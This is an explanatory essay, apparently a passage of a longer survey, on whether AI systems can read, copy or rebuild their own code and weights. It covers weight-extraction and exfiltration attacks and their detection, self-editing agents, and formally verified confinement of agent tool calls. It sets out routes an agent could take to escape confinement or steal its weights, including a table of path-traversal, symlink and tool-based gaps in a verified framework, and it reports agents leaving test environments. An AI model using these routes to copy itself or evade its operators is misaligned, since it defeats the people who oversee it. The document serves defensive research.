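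Someone who can run a program can write an equivalent one if its function is simple enough to learn from its outputs. For example, if a program adds a secret number to its input, running it on 0 reveals the number. A read barrier therefore can't keep an AI from rebuilding parts of its software that are this simple. Whether someone can recover a neural network's weights from its outputs is a harder question, discussed below.

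The researchers describe their example as somewhat contrived. Their theorem doesn't show that every program is impossible to obfuscate, and they suggest two weaker definitions of obfuscation that it doesn't rule out. A designer might still find a way to scramble an AI's code enough to make it hard to improve or to search for errors.

Scrambling would not stop the AI from copying itself, though. Barak and colleagues note that anyone given a scrambled program can at least output the scrambled program itself. That program does the same work as the original, so an AI could send it to another machine and run it there without understanding it. Scrambling can therefore supplement a read barrier against self-copying but can't replace it.

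### Writing a successor or an interpreter

Critics of the whole approach argue that a capable AI doesn't need its old code, because it could write a new AI from scratch and give it the same goal. On this view, rapid self-improvement depends on each AI being able to build a better one, whether or not the new code is based on the old. If the host refuses to run new machine code, the AI could run the new program as data, using an interpreter that it writes or already has.

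The critics are right about interpreters. Suppose the example program's fixed code reads a list of numbers from its data region and adds when it finds a 1, loads a value when it finds a 2 and jumps to another place in the list when it finds a 3. The program can then change its behaviour by changing the list, without changing or reading its machine code. The gadget attacks described earlier work similarly, because the attacker supplies a list of addresses as data and the program runs its existing code at those addresses.

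However, an interpreter doesn't show the AI any of its existing code, so the AI still has to write whatever it wants to run. The new program can't read address 0x1234 either, because it reaches memory only through the interpreter's own loads. It would also run more slowly. An AI that wanted full speed would have a reason to look for another machine, but it would first have to get out of the sandbox.

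Writing a successor takes far more ability than copying. To write an equivalent program without seeing the original, the AI would have to know what the original does and how to build a program that does the same. It would also need a way to test the result.

The critics reply that improving an existing AI is only slightly easier than designing a new one, so an AI that can do the first can probably do the second. This is plausible for an AI that already understands how to make itself more capable. Reading its code would save it some work, but it would need much of the same knowledge either way. The AI could also start from published research and open-source software.

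Rebuilding itself is less plausible for the AI in the original LessWrong thread, which was no smarter than a person. If a team of engineers built that AI, it would have to repeat their work on its own before it had a second copy. A read barrier is most useful against a system like this, which could spread if it had its code but couldn't rebuild itself without it.

The objection also assumes that the AI can give its successor the same goal. That is easy if the goal is a formula the AI knows. But the AI's behaviour may result from many parts of its code that it has never seen, and it may not be able to state its goal precisely enough to program it into a successor. It would then have to judge the successor by testing its behaviour, as human developers do. An exact copy avoids this problem because it has the same code. An AI that cares about its goals might therefore hesitate to build a successor,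 though one that only wants a more capable program might not.

The AI might also persuade an engineer to give it the code or to make a change it suggests. Someone has to be able to update its software, and a company has commercial reasons to do so often. Restricting the program's own reads wouldn't prevent such persuasion, so the makers would have to control who can see and change the code.

Building a successor may also take much more computing power than making a copy. A copy needs only storage and a machine that can run it. If the makers used a large data centre for months to produce the AI, a successor built in a similar way would need comparable resources, and the AI would have to obtain them without anyone stopping it.

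## Neural networks: weights, inference programs and who can read them

The example program has one body of object code, so "its own code" can only mean the bytes from 0x1000 to 0x1FFF. The phrase is less clear for present AI systems. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, or piece of text. Its behaviour depends mostly on a file of weights, which are the numbers produced by training. An ordinary program does the arithmetic with them.

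Four things could count as such a model's own code: the weights, the inference program that computes outputs from them, the scaffold and the training code. The scaffold is the software that feeds the model text, runs its tool calls (requests such as "open this file") and stores the results. The training code adjusted the weights until the network predicted text well.

| Part | Where it is | What reads it in normal use | What can keep it from the model |
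|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A file in the operator's storage, and GPU memory while the model runs | The inference program, as data | File permissions, encryption, separate machines, limits on outgoing traffic |
| Inference program | Object code on the inference server | The processors, as instructions | Execute-only memory, file permissions |
| Scaffold | Usually source files, often on the machine where the tools run | An interpreter such as Python's | File permissions, a separate process or machine |
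| Training code | The developer's code repository and training machines | Engineers and the training machines | Access rules for the repository |

To copy itself, an AI would need its weights and an inference program that can run them. It would not need its training code, and the copy could use a different scaffold. Anyone can download the source of widely used inference programs such as vLLM, but the AI could not easily get its weights elsewhere unless its makers had published them.

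Execute-only memory doesn't protect weights, because the processor never executes them. The inference program loads each weight from memory and multiplies it by another number. In the example, the weights would therefore be in the data region, and a load from 0x8010 would have to succeed. If the kernel made that page execute-only, the inference program would fault the first time it tried to load a weight. WebAssembly has the same limitation with interpreted programs.

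A designer could in principle write the weights into instructions as constants, as Lixom does with encryption keys. But the processor would then have to fetch billions of separate instructions for every token, instead of running a short loop over the data.

### Whether a network can read itself

Broolucks called the risk that an emulated neural network reads itself without permission "basically zilch". This is nearly right for a network that only exchanges text with its users. The inference program produces each token with a forward pass. It looks up a list of numbers for every token in the text so far, multiplies these lists by the weights layer by layer, and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token according to the scores, adds it to the text and starts again.

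A forward pass has no operation that returns a stored weight on request, such as "return the weight at 0x8010". The inference program determines which addresses it loads, and the input text affects this only in limited ways, such as by selecting a row in the token embedding table. The model could get around this only if carefully chosen text triggered a bug in the inference program, or if the outputs revealed the weights indirectly.

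Broolucks also imagined a network built directly as a circuit, without the extra wires needed to read out its values, so that not even its makers could copy it. Developers of language models instead keep the weights in ordinary files, because they have to load the same model onto many servers.

The claim is much weaker for a model with tools. When the model writes a tool call, the scaffold carries it out with whatever permissions it has. If the scaffold is allowed to open the file containing the weights, the model can run a command that copies the file. It can also use a short program to process the weights instead of reading billions of numbers as text. Operators often prevent this by running the tools on a different machine from the weights, but this protection comes from how they set up their machines and permissions, and would be the same for any other secret file. In 2026, OpenAI and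 Anthropic both disclosed cases in which AI agents had left the test environments meant to contain them.

A model with access to its weights may also be able to improve them. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let an open model with 27 billion weights edit a copy of itself. The model could run Python code to read and change the copy's weights, test the edited copy on practice problems, and inspect its hidden states, the intermediate numbers of a forward pass. The researchers blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to decide on every change itself.

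In the first eight sessions of the main experiment, the model abandoned its edits in five and submitted an edit in three. Two of the three submitted edits significantly improved its performance on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen, by 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points. For the 6.6-point gain, it added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. The edited model ran out of tokens less often, so at least part of the gain came from finishing more answers. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without giving an answer. Adding the same number to a setting across layers requires little knowledge of the individual weights, so blocking writes to the weights would matter as much here as blocking reads.

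Reading the weights mattered more in a second task. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with large random numbers, after which the copy solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with the typical one, found the damaged matrix, where the ratio was 1,397, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy then solved 33.0% of the test problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought it to 55.0%, so the changes to the other 19 lowered the score.

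Smaller models of the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, either made no edit or broke themselves. The study is a preprint about one family of models, and the researchers supplied the access, the tools and an initial diagnosis of the model's failures. It therefore doesn't contradict Broolucks, who was writing about reading without permission, but it weakens the idea that weights would be useless to a model because they have no names or comments.

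### Recovering weights from outputs

Someone who can't open the weights file may still be able to work out weights from what the network does with them. Suppose a network has one layer with the weights

W = [[2, −1], [0, 3]]

so that the input (x, y) gives the output (2x − y, 3y). The input (1, 0) returns (2, 0), which is the first column of W. The input (0, 1) returns (−1, 3), the second column. Two queries reveal all four weights, although the network has no operation for reading any of them.

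Real networks have a nonlinear step between layers, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If we apply ReLU to the example's output, (0, 1) returns (0, 3) and hides the −1, but (0, −1) returns (1, 0) and reveals it. Recovering the weights is harder with several layers because the observer sees only the last layer's output. Some information is also impossible to recover, because doubling all the weights leading into a ReLU unit and halving those leading out of it leaves every output the same.

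Researchers have recovered complete networks this way, but only small ones. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack on image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never active, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), such attacks typically need networks that compute with 64-bit numbers and don't work on larger models that use 16 bits.

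Language models also contain attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that a simple version is about as easy to recover as the matrix above. Their model has one attention unit, or head, and takes a sequence of items, each a list of d numbers. With a single item, the model has nothing to combine, so d queries reveal one set of weights directly. With two items, the output shows how the model divides its attention between them, which gives the observer an equation for the remaining weights. d² such queries are enough to find them all.

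For d = 4,096, that is about 16.8 million queries. The observer must also be able to submit any numbers and see precise outputs, whereas language models accept only tokens. Real models have many heads per layer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that different sets of weights in such a layer can give exactly the same outputs for every input, so no number of queries can show which set the model uses.

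The best-known attack on commercial language models recovered only the last layer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the fact that this layer turns a fairly short list of numbers into a much longer one. In one version of Meta's LLaMA model, it turns 4,096 numbers into scores for 32,000 tokens, so the lists of scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Once an observer has collected slightly more than 4,096 lists, each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists gives the model's width, and further algebra gives the layer's weights up to an unknown change of coordinates.

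OpenAI's service returned only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token, so the researchers could push tokens into the top five a few at a time. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version.

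In the LLaMA model, the last layer has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending their attack beyond that layer. OpenAI and Google changed their services after learning of it, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) notes that major models no longer offer the queries the attack relied on.

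Later work suggests that even the last layer is hard to determine more exactly. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, studied a method that removes most of the uncertainty about coordinates. They estimated that applying it to a model with 70 billion weights would require more than $16 million in queries, then thousands of years of computing. They caution that they extrapolated the computing time from much smaller cases.

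Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that a model's outputs don't contain enough information to recover the weights below the last layer. In a toy network whose inputs varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. Nobody has proved a similar result for a full-size language model.

This ambiguity protects the exact weights better than it protects the model. An AI trying to copy itself could use any weights that gave the same outputs. With enough computing power, it could also train another model on its own answers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that models trained this way usually perform significantly worse than the original.

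Noninterference helps little here, because two sets of weights that compute the same function satisfy it automatically. The operator wants to hide the function itself, and every answer necessarily reveals a little about it.

### Reports about internal states

Some researchers study whether a language model can report what is happening inside it, which is a different question from whether it can read its weights. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but during each forward pass the network computes activations, temporary numbers that depend on both the weights and the current text.

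In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a concept's pattern of activations to a running model and then asked the model about its internal state. Its answers were accurate in some circumstances. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used a stricter design. The researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking their question, so the text was identical with and without it. If the model still did better than chance, the information must have come from its activations.

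When the model had to identify one of nine concepts, its answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information, compared with about 3.2 for a perfect answer. A model with 27 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, has 432 billion bits of weights, so even a perfect answer would reveal almost nothing about them.

To count as introspective, a report must depend on the state it describes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests this by changing the state, leaving the visible text alone, and checking whether the report changes. Many statements that models make about themselves probably wouldn't pass. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking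 about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. So a model that describes how it works may be repeating what it learned about AI systems from its training text.

### Keeping the weights on the server

If the operator hasn't published the weights, whether a model can get them depends on ordinary security measures. The operator can limit which people and programs may open the file, and run the model's tools under an account that can't open it. Encryption protects the stored file and its backups from anyone without the key. But the inference server needs the weights in a usable form, so an intruder who controls the server can usually get them. Some processors and GPUs can encrypt memory in use, which reduces the number of people and programs the operator has to trust.

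The size of the weight file gives the operator another defence. Sending a terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second. An operator can cap the outgoing traffic of the machines that hold the weights, so that sending out a copy takes long enough for someone to notice. The cap can't be zero, because the servers have to send answers to users.

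An attacker who controls such a server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this. An inference program that picks tokens at random uses numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. A second, trusted server with the same model and seed can work out which token should have come next. Small differences in arithmetic sometimes change the result, so the check has to allow a few alternatives, and the attacker can hide information only in the choice between them. On a model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hiding information. In the paper's example, a one-terabyte model that could have leaked in about a day would take more than 200 days.

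The check assumes the inference software is the attacker. Rinberg and colleagues point out that it doesn't help if the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. If a model with tools read some of its weights from a file and wrote them in its answer, the trusted server would compute the same answer and find nothing wrong. The operator still has to prevent the tools from reading the file.

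Very slow leaks are also hard to detect. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a version of the check that operators can apply after every answer while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit. The check missed some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token, at least within the 250 answers tested. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000, so a limit that protects the weights may not protect the key to an encrypted backup of them.

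Compression makes traffic limits less effective. Brown and colleagues reduced a small model from 16 bits per weight to just over one, then restored most of its performance with some additional training. They describe this as a sixteen-fold compression, which would cut the 2.2 hours to about eight minutes, and they expect larger models to compress further.

Brown and colleagues model the gradual theft of a neural network's weights by assuming a fixed chance of detection each day. If this chance is 1%, a leak that takes 200 days goes unnoticed with a probability of 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the thief first compresses the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the leak takes 12.5 days and goes unnoticed with a probability of 88%. An operator should therefore set the limit on outgoing data according to the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, not the size of the file on the server.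 Of the defences they tested, Brown and colleagues favour a hidden mark in the weights that identifies a stolen copy, which can help investigators trace a theft but doesn't prevent it.

### Published weights

None of these measures can withhold weights that are already public. Many developers publish their weights so that anyone can run and modify the model, and a model with internet access can download them too. The weights of the model that Fan and colleagues studied are public. At 16 bits per weight, the file is about 54 gigabytes and takes a little over seven minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Deleting it from the original site wouldn't help much, since other people have copies.

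An operator could cut the model off from the internet, or allow connections only to a short list of sites that don't carry the weights. That restriction would then be the barrier, and hiding the local file would add little without it. The model would also need hardware to run its copy. Fan and colleagues ran each session behind their largest gains in a few hours on a single GPU, so for a model of this size, hardware isn't a serious obstacle to someone with money or stolen access.

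### Editing the scaffold

The scaffold is the part of an AI system most like the code in the original LessWrong thread. People write it as ordinary source text, with names and comments, so a model that can program can understand it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much an AI agent (a model plus its scaffold) can gain by rewriting its scaffold while the weights stay fixed.

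The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice and tested each change instead. Their first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. The agent studied records of its own performance, proposed a new feature and added it to its own Python code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive.

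The share of problems that the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole, to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best, and to take earlier attempts into account. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison shows how much the scaffold alone can matter.

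The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Performance improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that agents with better scaffolds were also better at improving scaffolds, as people who worry about self-improvement expect. The improvements carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used while making its changes, solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the final one. A run took about two weeks and was expensive.

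The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, Live-SWE-Agent, that develops the idea further by changing its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a problem.

An operator can stop an agent from reading its scaffold by running the agent's tools on another machine or under an account that can't open the scaffold's files. But an agent that can write and run programs could build a new scaffold if it had a way to send text to a model. The first agent in the experiment had only two tools, so a usable starting point is easy to write. Keeping the scaffold secret would more reliably protect its owner's ideas from being copied than stop an agent from improving.

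Preventing changes to the scaffold matters more, because the scaffold often decides which tool calls to allow. An agent that can edit it may be able to remove a permission check, perhaps while only trying to score better on a test. Zhang and colleagues prevented the agents from changing how the system selected them or maintained the archive, and ran them in sandboxes with time limits. They reported no harmful behaviour. For a more capable agent, the operator would want stronger evidence that these protections work, such as a proof about the code that checks each tool call.

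## Verified limits on what an AI agent may do

Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large language model will do, because its behaviour depends on billions of weights that no one can read as rules. But a model normally can't open a file or send a message without its scaffold, which is ordinary software, so some researchers prove things about the scaffold instead. Such a proof has to hold for every output the model could produce, so it doesn't depend on the model's goals or abilities.

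Software fault isolation confines every memory load, whatever address the program supplies. For an AI agent, the goal is software that confines every tool call in the same way, whatever the agent requests.

### Formal confinement

Formal confinement, a design based on Lampson's rules, puts an AI in a box. The user writes a specification in the proof assistant Lean, and the AI has to supply a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The program can leave the box only if Lean accepts the proof.

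The specification has a precondition P, which the user guarantees before the program runs, and a postcondition Q, which must be true afterwards. For a program C, the AI must prove the statement {P} C {Q}, known as a Hoare triple. In its usual form, the triple means that if P is true when C starts, Q is true when C finishes.

Suppose the user wants a program that makes an index i safe for the example program's table of 1,024 entries. P allows any integer, and Q is 0 ≤ i ≤ 1,023. The AI could answer:

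```
if i < 0 then i := 0
else if i > 1023 then i := 1023
```

The proof has three cases. A negative index such as −7,027 becomes 0, an index above 1,023 becomes 1,023, and any other index was already in range. The program "i := 0" also meets the specification, but it is useless because it always selects the same entry. To exclude it, the user has to add to the specification that an index already in range must stay the same.

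The prototype handles only imp, a toy language with variables, arithmetic, conditions and loops. An imp program can't open a file, contact another computer or read a clock, so it satisfies Lampson's rules almost automatically. An AI could still encode a message in its choice among the many programs that meet a given specification, much as Lampson's service could encode one in its bill.

The AI also needs computation to produce the proof. *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), a set of personal notes on the idea, explains the "verification burden" as the computation needed to prove a program correct divided by the computation needed to write it. The prototype's burdens ranged from 1.5 to 4.2, so an AI that used 1,000 tokens to write a program would need another 1,500 to 4,200 for the proof. According to the notes, the method did not work well with the leading models of the time and isn't meant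 to contain a scheming superintelligence.

Models have since become much better at this kind of work. On Verina, a set of programming problems that require machine-checked proofs, the best reported score rose from 18% in 2025 to 74% in 2026. A prototype for imp is still weak evidence about programs that use files and networks, the ones an operator would worry about.

### Proofs for code completions

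In *Vision Paper*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) applied proof-carrying code to programs that handle files. A language model on a company's server writes the code and a proof of safety, and the user's own computer checks the proof. As in Necula and Lee's scheme, the user doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the code.

The user chooses a safety property from a list, such as "no file path contains '..'", and can reuse it for every program instead of writing a specification for each task. The system attaches the property as a precondition to the functions that open, read or write files, and the generated code has to use these functions for anything dangerous. The model writes in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier tries to prove that each call satisfies its preconditions. If the verifier can't, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times.

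Kamran and colleagues tested the system on one task, adding a file name to the path of a fixed directory, /home/user/documents/. GPT-4's Python version simply joined the two. Since ".." means the directory above, the name "../../../etc/passwd" would lead out of that directory to the system's list of users. With the safety property in place, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny version that passed the verifier on the first attempt. This took about 3,350 tokens and cost 11 cents. The researchers had translated the safety property into preconditions by hand. One task is also too few to tell how often the method would succeed.

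The generated function has a precondition that the file name contains no dangerous pattern, but it doesn't test the name itself. Its proof therefore shows only that the function is safe when its callers pass safe names. A verified caller has to prove that its names are safe, but an unverified one could pass on an unchecked name from an untrusted source, so a program at the edge of the verified code has to test each name when it arrives.

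### Proving the framework instead

Formal confinement and proof-carrying completions both require a new proof for each program the model writes. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, instead prove a theorem once about an agent framework, the reusable software from which developers build scaffolds. They chose PocketFlow, which is only about 100 lines long, and believe theirs is the first such proof for any agent framework.

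In their Dafny code, the model is a method without a body. The proof can rely only on the method's return type, Action, which has four variants, so it has to hold for any value of that type at every step. The researchers call this a "havoc oracle". A more capable or more hostile model can only choose a different sequence of actions, and the proof covers every such sequence.

An action is a request the model outputs, and a boundary event is what the framework does in response, such as reading a file or calling a tool. If the framework refuses a request, it produces an event with no outside effect. A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state s before a step, the action a, the event e and the state s′ afterwards. It can therefore allow the model to output a request for a forbidden file as long as the framework doesn't read the file.

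The theorem relates a detailed description of the framework, I, to a simpler model of it, M. Its proof needs three facts:

1. M obeys the policy for every sequence of actions.
2. I and M start in matching states. Whenever I takes a step, M can take one with the same action and a matching event, and they end in matching states again.
3. If M's step obeys the policy, I's matching step does too.

By the second fact, M can follow I through any sequence of actions that the AI might choose. M obeys the policy at every step, so I does as well.

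The policy for PocketFlow lets an agent read files only inside a chosen workspace directory, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny compiles the verified code to Python. When the researchers gave the Python program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through the agent in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. That is far less work than the seL4 proof took, but PocketFlow is far smaller than seL4, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on large software.

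Moon and Varshney also found that a specification can pass every check without protecting anything. One of their test agents retrieved documents, and its sensitive operation was adding a document to the list of those it had read. Their policy template covered file reads, tool calls and steps, but not this list. When the language model could see the agent's code while writing the specification, it left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was then true because there were no tool calls. The specification passed all three automatic quality tests, even though nothing in the proof limited which documents the agent read.

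When the language model couldn't see the code, it recorded each reading of a document as a tool call, so the rule applied. The researchers had hidden the code for a different reason, to stop the model from writing a specification that just described what the program already did. They also propose testing that every rule has something to apply to.

### The weight file as a test case

Suppose an agent's tools run on a machine that stores the model's weights in /models/weights.bin, and the agent's workspace is /work. The operator wants a guarantee that no action opens the weight file. If the model outputs a request to read /models/weights.bin, the framework blocks it because the path doesn't start with /work, whatever else the model writes.

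The model could also request /work/../models/weights.bin, which starts with /work but leads to the weight file. The theorem that Moon and Varshney print for PocketFlow only compares the beginning of the path with the workspace's name. Unless some other code resolves the path first, the framework could open the weights without violating the theorem. The safety property from the code-completion experiment would catch this path, but not a symbolic link inside /work that points to the weight file.

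| Route to the weights | Does the PocketFlow theorem exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Reading /models/weights.bin | Yes |
| Reading /work/../models/weights.bin | No, because the path starts with /work |
| Reading a symbolic link in /work | No, for the same reason |
| Calling a tool that isn't on the list | Yes |
| Calling an approved tool that opens the file | No, because the rule only checks which tool it is |
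| Running Python code that bypasses the framework | No, because the theorem assumes this can't happen |
| Exploiting a bug in the kernel or a hardware fault | No, because the proof doesn't model either |
| Reading the weights from GPU memory | No, because this doesn't open a file |

The operator could close the gaps for file reads by fully resolving each path, checking that the resulting file is not the weight file, and then opening that same resulting file. A proof that this works would need a model of directories, links, and other programs that might change a link between the check and the opening.

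The remaining routes depend on the assumption, called effect exclusivity, that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the framework as a typed action. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend also running the framework inside an ordinary sandbox. They warn that including a general-purpose shell among the actions would reduce the guarantee to whatever the shell allows. Leaving out such a shell seriously restricts programming agents, which usually need to run commands.

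### Types for agent-written code

A programming agent that can write whole programs is more useful than one that has to choose from a short list of actions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that lets an agent write programs in Scala 3, a typed language, and uses the compiler to limit what those programs can access. TACIT checks each program before it runs.

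In TACIT, as in CHERI, code needs a capability to reach anything outside itself, but a TACIT capability is an ordinary value in the program, such as an object that stands for a file, and the compiler tracks it through types. If f is a file, a function of type String ->{f} Unit takes text, may use f and returns no useful value. A function of type String -> Unit can't use any capability, so it can't write a file or send a message.

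TACIT uses this distinction to let agents work with secrets that they can't reveal. It returns the contents of a secret file in a wrapper called Classified. An agent may apply a function to the wrapped text only if the function uses no capabilities, and the result is wrapped too. A function that writes the secret to f has f in its type, so the compiler rejects the program. If the agent prints the secret, only the user's terminal shows it, and the model receives a row of asterisks. The agent can also have a second, trusted model summarise the text, but that summary is wrapped as well.

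A program could bypass these rules by using unchecked type conversions, unsafe library modules or reflection (features that let a program inspect its own structure as it runs), so TACIT compiles agents' code in a "safe mode" that forbids all three. The protection still depends on the compiler, the run-time system and TACIT's library working correctly.

Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project that contained passwords and confidential documents. They gave each model 120 combinations of an ordinary task with hidden malicious instructions, and 11 direct requests for secrets. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With the wrapper, neither model revealed any. One of the attacks adapted from AgentDojo, an existing set of tests, succeeded.

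The restrictions did little harm to the agents' work. Three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more customer-service tasks by writing Scala programs than by making ordinary tool calls. MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% of a set of programming problems, down from 43.3%.

TACIT doesn't cover timing, so a program could still leak a secret bit by bit through how long it runs. TACIT also can't control what an outside command does once the agent starts it.

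To protect the weight file, an operator could give the agent's code a capability for /work only. The types would stop the code from forging another capability or keeping this one after its permission ended, but TACIT checks individual paths at run time, so the operator would have to trust the library to handle ".." and symbolic links correctly. Marking the weights as classified would protect them less. The agent couldn't send them out, but if it could write to the classified directory, it could produce an altered copy there without seeing a weight. That access would be enough to add the same number to a setting in every layer, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

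*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system in which the model writes parts of its own scaffold. When the program reaches a gap, the model fills it with code, and the compiler checks that code as if a programmer had written it there. The code can use only the variables and functions available at that point, so these define the agent's permissions. If any part fails the check, none of it runs. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from an account balance of 100 and then returns text where the program requires a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100.

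On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code the model wrote. LACUNA puts the scaffold's source text around the gap into the model's prompt, because the model needs it to write code that fits. LACUNA does not try to hide the scaffold, so the operator gives up secrecy for that part and relies on the compiler to limit what the model can do with what it reads.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

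In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wanted to require proofs for much more than an agent's access to files. GPUs would run only code that carried a proof of safety, and drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA would check proofs before acting. They called this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI).

They argued that even the most intelligent system can't prove a false statement, while a simple program can check a proof. One proof checker has only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore write the specifications and leave the AI to find the programs and proofs, without having to trust it. They considered neural networks too messy to verify, so they expected that an AI would generally turn what a network had learned into ordinary code for the final program.

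This argument is correct about proofs, but an adversary can exploit a gap in the specification without proving anything false. For example, the theorem may be true but cover the wrong property, so that a model can request /work/../models/weights.bin, which resolves to a file outside /work.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) divides the wider programme into a safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier, and critics have concentrated on the first two. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which to derive guarantees. He doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions accurately enough even if such rules existed. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part scheme only replaces the original problem with that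 of showing that the model matches the world. He would rather list specific threats and deal with them directly.

A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* favours proof-carrying code and thinks a programmer could prove that a machine never runs two motors in opposite directions. The commenter's harder example is a program that sends harmless-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database server. A specification that ruled this out would have to describe every system the program might contact, including bugs nobody has found. The commenter expects the same problem to be much worse in biology.

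Omohundro replied that engineers can design new systems that are provably safe. Chip designers, for instance, already work from simplified models and strict design rules. When another commenter asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he described the narrower aim of protecting computers, cryptography and other infrastructure against attacks by AI.

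Later proposals mostly argue for this narrower aim. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still includes formal models of the world in its research agenda, but says that they "remain challenging to construct". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proofs that limit which files a process can read and how much data it can send out, but acknowledges that proofs can't remove every risk. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their method because a rule about actions and files can't express them.

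Dickson's objection is much weaker against claims of this kind, because whether a program opened the weight file is a question about one computer and can be answered without a theory of chemistry. The objection still applies to the further claim that an AI without the file will do no harm. New impossibility results, such as *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), are also less of an obstacle than they may seem, because a checker that is allowed to reject safe programs doesn't have to certify all of them.

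Supporters can also better answer the complaint that proofs take too much work, because AI systems can now write many of them. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) proposes that people read the short statement to be proved while a computer checks the long proof. It notes that Amazon already uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing access rules. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, a plan from a British government research agency, would fund tools for fleets of AI agents that produce verified software.

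When proofs are easy to produce, mistakes in the statements they prove matter more. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that language models' translations of ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a translation can give false assurance. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that formal code can be as sloppy as any other. Moon and Varshney's empty list of tool calls is an example. A person reading the statement may miss such an error, so an operator should also try actions that the policy ought to forbid and check that the system blocks them.

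The survey also reports that, in one study of agents that carried out transactions, blocking most of the unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to a safely completed task. LACUNA avoids some half-finished work by rejecting a whole piece of code, but the compiler can't check whether a well-typed program does what the user wanted. The survey describes run-time monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps at a time.

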